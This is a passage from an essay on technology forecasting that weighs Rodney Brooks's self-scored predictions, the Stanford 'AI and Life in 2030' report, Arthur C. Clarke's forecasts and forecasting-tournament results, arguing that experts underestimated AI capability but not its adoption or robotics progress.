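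Kelly's dilemma is a good warning to forecasters, but it doesn't help them identify correct predictions, because nearly all absurd-sounding predictions are wrong as well. Brooks illustrates a related trap by imagining Isaac Newton being handed a smartphone. Newton would have no idea how it worked and so no idea of its limits. He might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold, but he would not guess that it needed charging. People who reason about AI far beyond today's are in the same position, and Brooks objects when they answer every doubt by saying that the technology will be more powerful than the doubter can imagine.

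### Bold forecasts that failed

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), by a Stanford University study panel, is the most systematic attempt to picture ordinary life with AI. It considers a typical North American city fifteen years ahead, in eight areas from transport and healthcare to entertainment. In the summary, the panel expected self-driving vehicles to deliver people and packages on time, and said this alone would change the layout of cities, "as traffic jams and parking challenges become obsolete".

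With about four years left, that looks far too bold. Driverless taxis operate in a limited number of cities, and they have caused traffic jams. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights to request confirmation from remote staff, and so many sent requests at once that they blocked junctions. On 4 July 2026 they contributed to a jam that lasted several hours across the north of the city. The Stanford panel also noted that several start-ups were developing AI-based robots for the home, mainly to keep people company. Ten years later, Brooks knows of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter.

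Brooks was one of the Stanford report's 17 authors, but he has since become known for criticising such optimism. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions, with dates, about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every year. Many readers in 2018 thought them very pessimistic. In his latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found that they had held up well but were "a little too optimistic".

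In July, Brooks (2026) settled several more of his forecasts in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had predicted that three things would arrive no earlier than 2028: robots that help an elderly person with tasks such as getting out of bed or washing, robots that carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door, and driverless taxis in 50 large American cities. He reports that no robot can reliably help an elderly person with even one such task, and he now considers it safe to count all three predictions as correct.

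This record is less impressive than it sounds. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if it happens sooner, so it would be equally correct if the event came in 2029 or never. Brooks also scores his own predictions. He partly discounts Waymo because remote staff can instruct its cars and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. He was also surprised by how fast SpaceX put its Falcon 9 rocket to use. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later.

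Brooks was right to doubt how soon robots would cope with stairs and front doors, but he misjudged what AI would soon do on a computer, especially with software. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first course. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Brooks expected something new and important in AI from 2023 onwards, but he admits he had no idea it would be language models.

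Clarke's own forecasts split in a similar way. In the talk in which he mocked the post office engineer, he predicted that within a couple of decades a kitchen machine would cook a month's dehydrated meals at the turn of a dial. Small robots directed by a central computer would do the chores, and specially bred chimpanzees might serve as domestic staff. None of this happened. His forecasts about information were much more accurate. He foresaw that people would read any newspaper in the world on a screen at home, work without going to the office and pay a flat rate for phone calls, although he expected the screens by about 1980.

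Clarke correctly predicted that people would be able to meet and do business at a distance, and he concluded from this that "the city is doomed". He thought it would take about a century because so much capital is tied up in buildings, but there has been little sign of it so far. Video calls are cheap, and most large cities are still growing. Clarke assumed that cities exist so that people can exchange ideas and do business, and he overlooked other reasons for living in one. Predicting the end of an institution because a machine can do one of its jobs is also a failure of imagination.

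### Which forecasts people remember

The post office engineer's remark about messenger boys is famous because he was wrong. Suppose experts predict that each of 100 new inventions will be a minor convenience, and they are right about 90 of them. The other ten change the world, and writers repeat what the experts said about those ten for the next century. A reader who knows only the famous quotations will conclude that experts always underestimate new technology, even though these experts were usually right.

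People remember bold forecasts even when they fail, as with flying cars, but they forget dull forecasts that come true. An example is the prediction in 1970 that most families in 2000 would still cook their own dinner.

The complaint dates back to at least 1963, when *The Shape of the Future*, a Harvard Crimson review of Clarke's book, found that most recent predictions looked "unaccountably timid" in retrospect. Someone who responded by making every forecast bolder would have done well on computers over the next sixty years but badly on household robots and holidays in space.

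Researchers can avoid this bias by recording forecasts beforehand and scoring all of them, as in the 2022 tournament. Among its 38 questions with known answers, participants were too cautious on those about AI but too bold on those about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also did no better than two mechanical rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend.

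Those rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Forecasts of little change tend to do well on such questions, but a collection of famous blunders makes them look bad.

### Where the criticism holds

Critics who call these forecasts too modest have their strongest case on AI capability, at least in software and mathematics. LEAP's experts and the participants in the 2022 tournament repeatedly underestimated AI on questions they answered before anyone knew the results. The criticism does not apply to robots, where even Brooks was slightly too optimistic.

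Raising forecasts of use by the same amount would be a mistake. The experts whose forecasts for programming problems were off by five years have so far been about right on hours of work, because people did not double their use of AI whenever a model's score doubled. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that technologies develop and spread on several very different time scales, and that many bad predictions come from jumping between them. Showing that the forecasts of use are too low would require evidence that adoption is speeding up, which the 2026 surveys of work hours don't provide.

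It is plausible that forecasts are too modest about the new arrangements AI could bring, but no scored record supports this because forecasters seldom ask about them. LEAP did ask when at least three companies, each with no more than five full-time employees, would report values of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave an even chance of this happening by the end of 2032. Such companies would be very unusual, but the question still assumes that companies, investors and employees will exist.

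The assumptions behind modest forecasts are hard to avoid, and bolder ones are no improvement if they lead to another prediction of a doomed city. Critics can fairly fault forecasters for leaving their assumptions unstated.
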